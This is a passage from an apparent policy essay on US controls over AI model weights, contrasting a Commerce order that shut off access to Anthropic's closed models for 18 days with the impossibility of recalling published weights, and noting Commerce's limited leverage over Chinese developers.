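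But the order did very quickly cut off any terrorist using either model, which no chip control can do. It worked because Anthropic held the only authorised copies of the weights and could switch the service off. Every lawful customer also lost access at the start, and most had to wait until the end of the 18 days to get it back.

Commerce could not have done this with published weights, because people would already have had copies on their own machines. American export rules also generally exclude information that is already public. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the weights of only certain advanced closed models. In November, BIS deleted that control along with the rest of the rule.

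The Commerce Department could in principle order an American developer not to publish a model's weights, though the developer might challenge the order in court as a restriction on speech. Commerce can't give that order to Moonshot or Z.AI in China, so its main influence over what they publish is through the chips they use for training.
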